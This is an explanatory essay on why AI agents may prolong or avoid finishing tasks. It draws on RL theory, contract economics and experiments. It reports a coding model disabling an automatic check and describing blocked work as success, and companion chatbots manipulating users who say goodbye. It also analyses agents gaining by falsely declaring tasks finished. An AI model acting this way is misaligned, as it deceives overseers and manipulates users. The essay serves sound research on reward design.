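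An experiment with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an open model for programming, measured how the size of a job affects early stopping. The model had to set up an automatic check that blocks faulty code, fix any errors it found, and save its work with the check in place. The experimenters planted 10, 51 or 258 errors and ran each version 100 times, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

| Errors planted | Runs that quit without saving | Of these, runs with no repairs at all | Median steps before quitting |
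|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The more errors there were, the sooner the model gave up. It completed the job honestly in only 15 runs, all with 10 errors. In the other runs where it saved anything, it had bypassed the check, for instance by disabling it. With 258 errors, the job would not have fitted into 100 steps, but the model never calculated this. It read the error count, did not fix the errors, and often described the blocked attempt as a success.

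The experimenters then added a few sentences about grading to the version with 258 errors. The model began a genuine repair in 1 of 100 runs when it was told that only a complete solution would earn credit, and in 41 when it was told that credit would be proportional to the errors fixed. None of those 41 runs finished, but 18 ran out of steps while still making repairs. Under each rule, 12 runs got around the check.

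A promised reward can change how long a language model works, even if the model never receives it. The model rarely mentioned this influence, referring to grading in only 7 of the 100 runs with partial credit. Varying the promised points is therefore a practical way to test whether an agent preserves a reward source, and reading the agent's explanations is a poor substitute.

Partial credit also differs from a reward for each step because it depends on how many errors the agent fixes. The number of errors didn't grow, so the agent had nothing to gain by leaving some for later. The experiment shows that a promised reward can keep a model working, but it doesn't show that a reward would lead a model to avoid finishing.

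The rewards developers use in training encourage both longer and shorter work. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon whom Nolan interviewed, says that the people who graded models' answers preferred longer ones, so models learned that longer answers score higher. This resembles the help-desk agent whose reward per ticket rises while the ticket waits, because the model gains from a better final score rather than from a stream of reward that stops when the task ends.

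Long answers are expensive, however, and Singhal adds that too much pressure to be concise can make models do less than users ask. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training of Cursor's programming model includes a penalty that rises with length at a decreasing rate. This discourages prolongation and encourages quick answers to easy requests, but leaves room for longer work on hard ones.

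### When the agent judges its own progress

An agent that misjudges its progress can stop too soon or go on too long. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups, which were counted by a simulator the agent couldn't reach. The agent made six rounds of changes in each of nine runs, and in all 54 rounds it claimed to have improved the site. Sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56 percent of those rounds.

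The runs differed in who decided whether to keep a change. In three of them, the agent's own claim was enough to keep a change, so every change was kept. Sign-ups in these runs rose from an average of 33.3 to a peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7. In one run, the agent removed obstacles and rewrote the page in the first three rounds, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. In the next three, it added more persuasive text and an email field, and sign-ups dropped to 91.

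A stronger model that read the files and the changes did only somewhat better as a judge. On average, 44 percent of the changes it accepted in a run reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5 percent of the real improvements. These runs ended at 86.7 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 for runs that used the simulator's count to accept or reject changes. But when Park and Choi replaced the goal with a list of visible features, such as a form with an email field, the same judge accepted no useless changes.

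Software companies already sell one remedy. VentureBeat describes a Claude Code feature called /goals, in which a second model checks after every step whether the agent has reached the user's goal. Park and Choi's results suggest that such a check should work well if success is visible in the files, but much less well if success depends on events outside them.

The researchers fixed the number of rounds in this experiment, so the agent didn't choose to continue, and it earned nothing for each round. The later rounds therefore show misjudged progress, but there was no reward source to preserve. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only three runs per arrangement.

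The case that prompted Park and Choi's work comes closer to preservation. Over six weeks, an agent running a consumer website went through 61 rounds of work under a rule that counted new analysis as progress. Every round Park and Choi evaluated under this rule passed, while the site's results stagnated. The agent's behaviour reversed when a separate program began to judge it by those results. Analysis resembled a reward source in that it could have kept earning approval indefinitely. But the criterion and the judge changed together in a single deployment, and nobody tested whether the agent could have achieved the results earlier.

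### Companion apps that answer a farewell

Some products do try to prolong their use. Companion apps offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner, and their owners usually earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and sent a farewell after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

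| App | Carried advertising | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot needed the user, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

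De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people in the chat. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said there was one more thing it wanted to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. People also stayed longer after the other four replies than after the neutral one, though only for 42 seconds after the least effective.

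The hint of something more made people curious, and manipulative replies in general provoked some of them to answer in anger. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 75.4 percent of 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

The reward source here is the user's continued attention, and the company benefits from it. All the apps except Flourish sold paid extras at the time, and three carried advertising. The chatbot gains nothing from a longer conversation unless the company trains it on how long people stay. If the company wants users to stay, the chatbot is doing what its designer intended, and the conflict is between the company and the user. The study is therefore not evidence that an agent avoids completing its designer's task.

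It also doesn't show why the chatbots gave these replies. A company might instruct or train its chatbot to keep users from leaving. But a model playing a clingy character could produce the same lines by imitating fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly picked popular characters, some of which may have been clingy.

Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, fits the view that the business model matters, but it is only one app. Among the other five, the apps with advertising had both the highest and the lowest rates. Even a low rate can affect many people, since Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

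The tactics may not even benefit the companies. In a final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the replies that prolonged conversations also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that judges its chatbot by the length of each conversation could therefore lose users.

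## Contracts for workers whose pay stops when the job is done

A city pays a bounty on pests to get rid of them, but the catchers earn money only while pests remain. The French colonial government of Hanoi ran into this problem in 1902. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the episode and recounted it to Franceschini (*The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*) and Gilbert (*Interview with Michael G. Vann*, 2018). Brown rats had colonised the city's new sewers, and officials feared that they would bring plague. When the sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, the city offered the public a small sum for each rat. Officials asked only for the tails, because they didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall.

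After about three months, rats without tails were found outside Hanoi. People had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so they could breed. Villagers in the suburbs were farming rats, and smugglers were bringing in more from all over northern Vietnam.

The daily totals are the best-documented part of the story. Vann found about a hundred printed forms in a colonial archive, dated April to July 1902. The totals rise from a few hundred rats a day to more than 20,000 at the peak, then fall to zero, and nothing in the file explains why. Vann filled in the rest over many years from other archives, memoirs and medical records. The forms can't show whether the bounty made the infestation worse, because the number of tails delivered doesn't indicate how many rats were still alive. The better-known story that people in colonial Delhi bred cobras for a bounty is an anecdote, although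 economists named the "cobra effect" after it.

Rat farming fits the theory of harvesting. Hunters in the sewers competed for rats, but a farmer with a cage was the sole owner of the rats in it and could wait for them to breed. Paying for tails made farming even more profitable, because a rat could keep breeding after it had earned its bounty. But no single villager could have rid Hanoi of rats, so the farmers weren't holding back from a task they could complete. The incentive to hold back is easier to isolate when one principal, the person who wants the result, funds one worker who can deliver it.

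### The price of honest work

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) extends the pair's 1998 model of venture capital. An investor funds a research project, and an entrepreneur controls the money. Success "automatically stops the flow of funds", so the entrepreneur may do better to divert the money to private use and ask for more. The funding is then a reward source, and diverting it preserves that source, because a project can't succeed if nobody works on it.

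In a simple version, the principal provides an amount *c* each period. If the worker uses it, the project succeeds with probability *p*, the worker gets a bonus *b*, and the funding ends. If the worker keeps it, the project stays where it was. Let *W* be what it is worth to the worker to have funding again next period. The two choices are then worth

$$\text{using the money: } pb + (1-p)\gamma W, \qquad \text{keeping it: } c + \gamma W.$$

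Using the money is at least as good when

$$b \ge \frac{c}{p} + \gamma W.$$

The first term offsets the temptation in the current period, since the worker gives up *c* for a chance *p* of the bonus. The second compensates the worker for the future funding that success would cut off.

*W* depends on how long the funding can last and is zero with one period left. If the principal always offers the smallest sufficient bonus, the worker gains equally from working and from keeping the money. Without discounting, each remaining period therefore adds *c* to the value of the job. With c = 1 and p = 0.2, the bonus has to be 5 with one period left, 6 with two, 7 with three and 14 with ten.

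The bonus is higher at the start only because a worker who succeeds early gives up more periods of funding; the work is equally hard throughout. If the funding has no end date and the worker doesn't discount, no bonus is large enough. At γ = 0.99, the job is worth 100 to a worker who keeps the funding every period forever, and the bonus has to be 104, although an honest worker would need only five periods of funding on average to succeed. If success were certain (p = 1), the formula would give 100, the same threshold as for the single agent choosing between an ongoing reward and a completion bonus.

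### What a deadline saves and what it costs

The principal can reduce these bonuses by setting a deadline. Suppose the result is worth 20 to the principal, both sides know that the project can succeed, and neither discounts. The principal's expected gain, after paying for the funding and the bonus, is as follows:

| Deadline in periods | Bonus for success in the first period | Chance of success | Principal's expected gain |
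|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 49% | 4.32 |
| 5 | 9 | 67% | 5.08 |
| 10 | 14 | 89% | 3.39 |
| 15 | 19 | 96% | −0.53 |

The best deadline is five periods, so the principal abandons about one project in three. Each of those projects would still be worth continuing with an honest worker, because another period costs 1 and has an expected benefit of 4. But the prospect of a sixth period would raise the bonus in each of the first five. Overall, a sixth period would add 0.98 to the project's expected value and 1 to the worker's expected pay.

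Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, derive the same trade-off in continuous time. They let the worker's gain from diverting funds, φ per unit of time, be smaller than the amount diverted. If breakthroughs arrive at rate λ and the result is worth Π, the best deadline is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda\Pi - c}{\phi}\right),$$

and the reward for success at any moment is φ times the sum of 1/λ and the time left. With λ = 0.2, Π = 20 and c = φ = 1, this gives a deadline of about 5.5 periods, and again one project in three fails to meet it. If the worker enjoys only half the value of the diverted money, the deadline lengthens to about 9 periods and the share of abandoned projects falls to one in six. As φ approaches zero, the best deadline becomes infinitely long, so the principal needs a deadline only because of the worker's temptation.

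### When the worker reports progress

Green and Taylor mainly study a project that needs two breakthroughs in a row, such as finding a promising compound and then showing that it works. Only the worker knows when the first has happened, but the principal sees the second because it completes the project.

A single deadline now works badly. A worker who is still on the first stage when time is short has almost no chance of achieving both breakthroughs, so he diverts the remaining funds. At λ = 0.2, the chance of two breakthroughs is about 1.8 percent with one period left and 0.5 percent with half a period left. Halving the time left divides the chance of success by almost four but only halves what the worker can divert.

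The principal would like to dismiss workers who have made no progress by then. But a worker who faces dismissal for answering "no" will answer "yes" and divert the funds until the final deadline. Green and Taylor cite a survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners had come across false reports.

One remedy is to pay workers to admit failure. If the principal offers a severance payment equal to what the worker could divert in the remaining time, the worker gains nothing by lying, and the principal saves any difference between the cost of funding and the worker's gain from it. The best contract improves on this by keeping these workers on the project. The principal sets a soft deadline and asks for a report when it arrives. A worker who reports progress gets a short, fixed period to finish, while one who reports none goes on probation, during which the principal ends the project at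 random, with a constant probability per unit of time. A worker who reports a breakthrough during probation gets the same short period to finish.

During probation, the time remaining stops running down, so a worker still on the first stage has time for both breakthroughs and a reason to try. A worker who has already made the first breakthrough prefers to report it, because staying silent risks cancellation. The principal doesn't need any reports before the soft deadline.

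Green and Taylor also find that the principal gains by making reports slightly burdensome to submit, for example by requiring paperwork, and by making the first stage moderately harder than the second. Preventing workers from seeing their own progress makes the principal worse off.

### When the principal cannot promise to stop

Green and Taylor assume that the principal keeps every promise, including the promise to give up at the deadline. In the five-period example, the principal would gain by breaking that promise. After the deadline, one more period costs the principal 1 and gives a 20 percent chance of a result worth 20, minus a bonus of 5, so the expected gain is 2. A worker who expects the extension will treat the fifth period as the second-last, and a bonus of 5 will no longer be enough.

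Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer setbacks late on. Their best contract again relies on chance. The sponsor randomly cancels or extends the project, which can lead to very large overruns. A sponsor who can't commit to the random choice grants more time.

In Bergemann and Hege's model, the investor can't commit to ending the funding and protects itself by releasing money more slowly. They begin with an investor who can see the entrepreneur divert money from the project but can't prove it in court. After a diversion, both sides know the project is exactly as promising as before, so the entrepreneur can ask for the same funding again.

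If a project is certain to succeed eventually, with the same *c* and *p* per period and a discount rate of 0.05, diverting the money forever would be worth 1/0.05 = 20 to the entrepreneur. The investor will fund the project at full speed only if the result is worth at least 30, which covers the expected cost of the work (5), the entrepreneur's immediate temptation (5) and the lost stream (20). If the result is worth only 20, the entrepreneur's temptation leads the investor to fund the project half the time, which doubles the expected time to completion. The slower funding also halves the value of the stream to 10, so a bonus of 15 is enough to keep the entrepreneur working, and the remaining 5 just covers the investor's costs.

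If the project may be impossible, each honest failure also makes both sides more pessimistic. With a result worth 20, it would be efficient to continue until the probability that the project can succeed falls to 25 percent. In equilibrium the investor stops at 50 percent, because the result has to cover both the cost of the work and a reward large enough to outweigh the worker's temptation not to do it. Funding slows to a very low rate before that point.

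An investor who can't see the diversion may be better off than one who can. The investor treats every period without success as bad news about the project, even if the entrepreneur did nothing in that period. Eventually the investor becomes too pessimistic to continue, so the entrepreneur can't prolong the funding forever. But the entrepreneur now knows more than the investor and can use that to earn more. The 2001 version concludes that the benefit to the investor always outweighs the harm. Hege and Bergemann (2005) describe only a trade-off in the abstract of the published version, *The Financing of Innovation*.

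Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, analyse a similar relationship. The more a worker stands to earn after a failure, the more it costs to motivate the worker now, so the principal has a reason to make the project's future less attractive. In the efficient equilibria, the worker experiments as much as possible at first, and then the worker and principal switch to the worst available equilibrium for the rest of the relationship. This switch acts like a deadline, even though the principal can't commit to future actions. In a talk on an earlier version, also titled *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*, Samuelson describes the result as a relationship that weakens or ends inefficiently early.

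Such a threat is believable only if it would be carried out after a diversion. Bergemann and Hege consider an investor who provides full funding until the first diversion and half-speed funding forever after. In the example with a result worth 20, honest work at full speed is worth 12 to the entrepreneur and the future after a diversion is worth 10, so the threat should keep the entrepreneur honest. But after a diversion, both could agree to forget it and return to full speed. The entrepreneur would gain, and the investor would still break even, so Bergemann and Hege rule out such threats. The same objection may apply to Hörner and Samuelson's switch to a bad equilibrium if the two sides can renegotiate.

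### A tax at the end date

A principal can charge a worker for the state in which the worker leaves things, instead of paying for completion. Kharroubi, Lim and Mastrolia (2019), in *Regulation of renewable resource exploitation*, study a regulator who wants a harvester to leave enough of a natural resource at a fixed end date. The harvester can also restock the resource. The regulator observes the stock but not the harvesting, and imposes a tax at the end, which can be negative.

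In their numerical example, the stock starts at 1.2, the level at which it would stop growing without harvesting, and the regulator wants 0.9 left after one unit of time. Without a tax, the harvester's best rate would be 1, meaning a harvest per unit of time equal to the current stock. That would leave about 0.63, ignoring random fluctuations. With the tax, the harvester in the plotted run starts at a rate of about 0.6, slows down as the date approaches, and begins restocking after about 93 percent of the time. The average final stock over 1,000 simulated runs reaches the target.

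A tax on the final state leaves the harvester free to decide how to get there. When Kharroubi and colleagues removed the option to restock, the harvester took less from the start, because it could no longer profit from harvesting more early and restocking at the end. The average stock was higher at every moment. The regulator also needs the whole history of the stock to calculate their near-optimal tax, so a final inspection is not enough.

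A designer who wants to clear a stock of software defects would reverse the tax and charge the agent for any that remain. In the earlier example with search costs, finding the last defect would cost the agent 10 and earn it 1. A charge of slightly more than 9 per defect still open at the end date would make that defect worth fixing, as would a flat charge of 20 if any remained. But the agent could still hold defects in reserve until close to the date, and if hiding them cost less than fixing them, it would have a reason to hide them.

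### What carries over to a trained agent

The bonus formula also applies to an AI agent that maximises its return, where *c* is the reward it can collect in a step without advancing the task and *W* is the value of reaching the next step with the task still open. A designer could use the schedule of 5, 6 and 7 directly, by giving a completion bonus that shrinks as the episode nears its end. But an agent that rarely receives the bonus in training may still not learn to work for it.

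The argument for giving up on a third of all projects depends on the bonus being paid out of the principal's profit. A designer can raise a reward from 5 to 1,000 by editing a number. Computing time still costs money, but the designer doesn't have to shorten the project just to keep the bonus down. A larger bonus has a different drawback when success is judged by an automatic check that can be fooled, because it gives the agent more reason to fool the check. This problem doesn't arise in these models, where the principal can always recognise success.

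Designers can often remove the temptation to prolong a task. An investor has to give the entrepreneur money that the project needs but that the entrepreneur would also enjoy spending. An AI agent needs computing time and tools, but these aren't rewards unless the designer counts them as rewards or training has led the agent to value them. If the agent isn't rewarded for each step, it has no stream of rewards to protect. Green and Taylor note that their problem disappears if the worker merely dislikes effort, gains nothing by diverting funds and can't succeed without working. With an effort cost of 1 per period, a bonus of 5 is then enough however many periods remain, because an idle worker gets nothing from being kept on.

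Green and Taylor also assume that the worker has no savings and that the principal can't impose fines. A worker with enough money could buy the project at the start and keep the whole result, so they would have no reason to delay. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, allow payments in both directions. They find that, with full commitment, inefficiency generally arises only when hidden effort is combined with both private knowledge of the worker's ability and private learning about the project. A designer can fine a program by making a reward negative, and the fine isn't limited by the program's savings. For example, a penalty of 1 per step would cancel a reward of 1 per step.

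The program also cannot turn the contract down. Kharroubi and colleagues require the tax to leave the harvester with at least a minimum expected utility, which in their example is what it would have without regulation. They also assume that the harvester dislikes risk, whereas an agent trained on expected return is indifferent to it. Neither assumption limits the penalty a designer can set for an unfinished task.

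Like the worker in Green and Taylor's model, an agent that has spent hours on a codebase may know things about its progress that its overseer doesn't. But the worker in the model always knows which stage the project has reached, while an agent can be mistaken. The website agent in Park and Choi's experiment often got its reports wrong, and an incentive to report honestly can't correct that kind of error.

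A training program applies the designer's rule without renegotiating it, but a commitment problem can still arise because the agent learns from the endings it experiences, not from the planned deadline. If the program grants one extra step in half of all episodes, the bonus at the supposed last step has to be 5.5 instead of 5. If it always grants another step, the agent has no deadline to learn. The way the learning algorithm treats a time limit can have the same effect.

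## How the design of an episode's ending changes the incentive

The agent in the earlier example earns 1 per step in a loop and can finish in one step for a bonus of 50, with γ = 0.99. Looping forever has a discounted return of 100, so the agent never finishes. A designer who wants the task done can stop the episode early, keep giving the agent reward after it finishes, or change the rewards for looping and finishing. Some of these changes only postpone completion, and others give the agent a reason to end the episode without doing the task.

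### Two ways to learn from a time limit

Suppose the program stops every episode after 50 steps. Whether this puts any pressure on the agent depends on one line of the learning algorithm. Temporal-difference methods keep an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the future reward from each state. After a step that earns *r* and leads to state *s′*, they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target *y*. If the program treats the time limit as a termination, the target is

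$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ended for any reason, including the time limit,}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If it treats the limit as a truncation, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } s' \text{ is a terminal state,}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.}\end{cases}$$

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) recommends the first target when the deadline is part of the task, and the second when the limit is only a training convenience. With the first, an agent that knows how much time is left loops for 49 steps and finishes on the 50th, for a return of 69.4. With the second, looping is still worth 100, so the agent loops until the program cuts it off.

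The second update target works well for tasks that should go on indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, an agent learned to push a cube to a series of goal positions. Its training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one goal, but in tests of 1,000 steps it reached far more goals than an agent trained with the first update target. For the looping agent, however, the second update target removes the deadline's effect on the incentive, so a designer who uses it needs some other way to make finishing worthwhile.

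Some programs for training language models do neither. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) leave a run out of the update if it exceeds the maximum length. They argue that badly chosen rewards for such runs make training unstable, and that dropping the runs lets the model use a longer limit later. Under this rule, the looping agent would learn only from runs it finished, so runs that never finished would not count against looping. A run that finished on the 50th step would score 69.4 and one that finished immediately would score 50, so training would favour finishing late.

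### Agents that can and cannot see the clock

To finish on the last possible step, the agent has to know which step it is on. Many standard environments don't include the time in the agent's observations. The agent then receives conflicting targets for the same state, because most loop steps lead to further reward but the last one doesn't.

In the example, an agent that always loops reaches the limit on one loop step in 50. Looping once more and then finishing appears to be worth 1 + 0.98 × 0.99 × 50, or 49.5, which is less than 50, so the agent learns to finish at once. It then no longer reaches the limit, so looping once before finishing appears to be worth 1 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.5, and the agent goes back to looping. Pardo and colleagues identify this dependence of the apparent value on the agent's own behaviour as a source of unstable training.

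In experiments on 19 simulated control tasks, agents performed significantly better and more stably when they received the remaining time as an input. The difference was clearest with no discounting (γ = 1), where training without this input often failed badly. For instance, the hopping robot learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for not falling over. This differs from preserving a reward source, despite the resemblance, because the hopping task has no completion to avoid and the robot was giving up the larger reward for moving forward.

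Letting an agent see how much time remains encourages last-minute behaviour. In one test problem, the agent can stay where it is and score nothing, or jump once for 1 point into a trap where it loses 1 point per step. An agent with a clock learns to jump on the final step. The hopping robot, when it could see a limit of 300 steps, learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, and the episode stopped before the fall could lower its score.

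Waiting is also risky if finishing can fail. Suppose each attempt to finish succeeds nine times in ten and earns nothing when it fails. The best plan in the looping example is then to start trying two steps before the limit, which leaves the task undone in one run in a hundred. An agent that started immediately would almost never leave it undone.

Near a deadline, doing nothing can be the right choice. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. The agent that could observe the remaining time stayed put when it was too far away to reach either goal in time, while the agent that couldn't set off for the nearest goal anyway. An evaluator who did not know about the limit might think the first agent was refusing to do the task.

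### Paying the agent after it finishes

A designer can also make every episode last a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent finishes the task. This doesn't change the incentive by itself, because if the agent earns nothing after completion, the remaining steps are worth zero, the same as a terminal state.

If the agent earns *q* per step after it finishes, another step in the loop gains 1, loses 0.50 by delaying the bonus, and gives up *q* one step later. Finishing at once is better if 0.99*q* exceeds 0.50, so *q* only has to be above about 0.505, roughly half the loop's reward per step. With *q* = 1 and episodes of 50 steps, finishing immediately returns 88.5, compared with 69.4 for finishing on the last step. The best evidence that this works is that Knox and Stone's robots reached the water more often when reward continued afterwards.

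The designer now needs a reliable test of completion. An agent that fools the test gains 88.5 instead of 50. An agent that can undo the task and finish it again may find a new way to collect reward repeatedly.

Kostrikov's work on imitation learning gives a way to learn *q* from examples instead of choosing it by hand. The aim is to correct the bias towards survival or an early end that comes from valuing the terminal state at zero. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They add it to the expert's recordings as well, marked by one extra number in the input. The discriminator can then learn whether an expert would have ended the episode, and it assigns the absorbing state a reward $r_a$ accordingly. The return from the final step becomes

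$$R_T = r_T + \gamma r_a + \gamma^2 r_a + \cdots = r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the looping example, a reward of 1 in the absorbing state would make finishing worth 50 + 99 = 149, compared with 100 for looping. Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they calculated the absorbing state's value directly from the formula than when the algorithm built it up gradually.

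The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People had demonstrated both tasks in virtual reality. With an always-positive reward and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely to learn from 600 demonstrations, but it soon learned to imitate them when the absorbing state was included.

In the hopping robot task, the bias helped the agent. Researchers fixed the discriminator's output at one half, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent learned nothing about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, outscoring an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A reward that discourages finishing can therefore appear to work on tasks where the aim is to keep going.

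Jena and colleagues object that the absorbing state is the same however the episode ends. In one of their tasks, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still shut. In another, any of four doors ends the episode and only the red one is correct. If most of the reward comes from having finished, opening the wrong door can bring almost as much reward as opening the right one. The absorbing-state method settled on inferior policies in tasks where a wrong action could end the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the designer also has to wrap the environment to add the extra state, which requires access to the environment's code.

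They propose a reward that can be positive or negative:

$$r = \log D - \log(1-D),$$

where *D* is high for moves that resemble the expert's. If a perfect discriminator gives *R* for a correct move and −*R* for a wrong one, a loop of one wrong and one correct move nets −R + γR, which is negative for any γ below 1. Looping then always earns less than finishing, and so does taking a false exit.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised this formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy moves, so nearly all rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. This criticism and Jena's proof can both be correct, because the proof assumes a perfect discriminator and the criticism concerns early training. Jena and colleagues got better results with their formula in tasks with false endings, but those tasks took the expert only about ten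 steps, and each result is an average of three runs.

### Larger bonuses and step penalties

The simplest remedy is to change the reward values. In the example, either a bonus above 100 or a penalty above 0.50 on every step before completion is enough.

The penalty is easier to set correctly if the designer is unsure how patient the agent is. At γ = 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000, while the penalty would only have to exceed 0.95. As γ approaches 1, the required bonus grows without limit, but a penalty of 1 is always enough. Either could be too small if the loop pays more than the designer thinks. If it pays 2 per step, the original agent needs a bonus above 200 or a penalty above 1.50.

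Penalties give the agent a reason to end the episode any way it can, including by falsely declaring the task finished. Suppose there is no loop, doing the task properly takes 20 steps, and the agent can instead declare it finished immediately. If the check rejects the declaration, the episode ends without a bonus. The table shows how often the check would have to accept a false declaration for lying to be a better plan than doing the task.

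| Penalty for each step before the last | Value of doing the task | False declarations accepted at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3 | 83% |
| 1 | 23.9 | 48% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 13% |
| 3 | −10.8 | None: quitting is better anyway |

A larger bonus makes the agent more tolerant of penalties. With a bonus of 150 and a penalty of 1, the break-even rate is 71 percent instead of 48. But if the check is bad enough, the larger bonus also makes cheating more profitable.

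Jena and colleagues found that in their door tasks, agents trained on always-negative rewards failed to learn the task if there was a quicker way to end the episode. Penalizing only the unwanted action avoids some of this risk. For example, Metoyer's penalty for each button press restored task completion without penalizing every step.

### Potential-based shaping

Many reward loops exist only because a designer added rewards to help the agent learn. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

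The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth, and it can repeat this without limit.

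Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. For a move from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Consider any cycle of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k$ that returns to its start, so that $s_k = s_0$. If γ = 1, the extra rewards around the cycle add up to

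$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\bigl(\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\bigr) = \Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_0) = 0,$$

because the potentials in between cancel. In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 per step towards the goal, so a step back now costs an extra 3. Going back and forth loses 2, just as it did before the designer added anything.

With discounting, the same cancellation leaves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\bigr) = -(1-\gamma^k)\,\Phi(s_0).$$

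With potential-based shaping, the discounted extra rewards around a cycle don't cancel out, and their sum is positive if the potential Φ is negative at the start of the cycle. If Φ is −10 there and the discount factor γ is 0.99, going round a two-step cycle gains about 0.20. This gives the agent no reason to go round, provided that terminal states have a potential of zero and Φ is bounded. Under those conditions, the discounted extra rewards from state $s_0$ onward always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Here that is 10, and an agent that finishes at once gets all of it immediately. Since every policy's return changes by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

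Whether a potential can stop the agent from looping depends on why the loop is rewarded. If the reward of 1 per step was only meant as encouragement, the designer can replace it with a potential. With a potential of 10 in the loop, looping forever is worth −10 and finishing is worth 40, so finishing is better by 50, the full value of the bonus. But if the 1 per step is part of the real reward, adding the potential makes looping worth 90 and finishing 40. The agent keeps looping because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, including one the designer doesn't want.

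Giving a terminal state a nonzero potential can undo the guarantee. Suppose the loop has a potential of 0, and a dead end that terminates the episode has a potential of 60. The agent gains 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 by entering the dead end, which is more than the bonus for doing the task. Setting the dead end's potential to zero removes the gain. Treating a time limit as a termination causes the same problem, because the agent keeps credit for whatever potential it had when the episode stopped.

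The best potential would be the optimal value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would not need the agent to learn. Klassen describes rougher estimates. In a grid where moves succeed 80 percent of the time, one choice is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, the potential can rise with each flag.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a closely related result to Porteus in 1975, and report that Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Ng and colleagues also showed a partial converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. According to the notes, the proof of the converse needs an extra assumption about how the environment moves between states.

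Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to loop, but the theorem is about optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will stop looping. Metoyer's hunger reward had much the same form, and many agents farmed it anyway.

### Paying each event once, and capping the total

A designer can also reward each useful event only the first time it happens. If the loop in the example consists of three targets worth 1 each, the agent collects all three and then finishes, for a return of 51.5. It finishes three steps later than it could, which is a small drawback if the rewards help it learn how to reach the finish.

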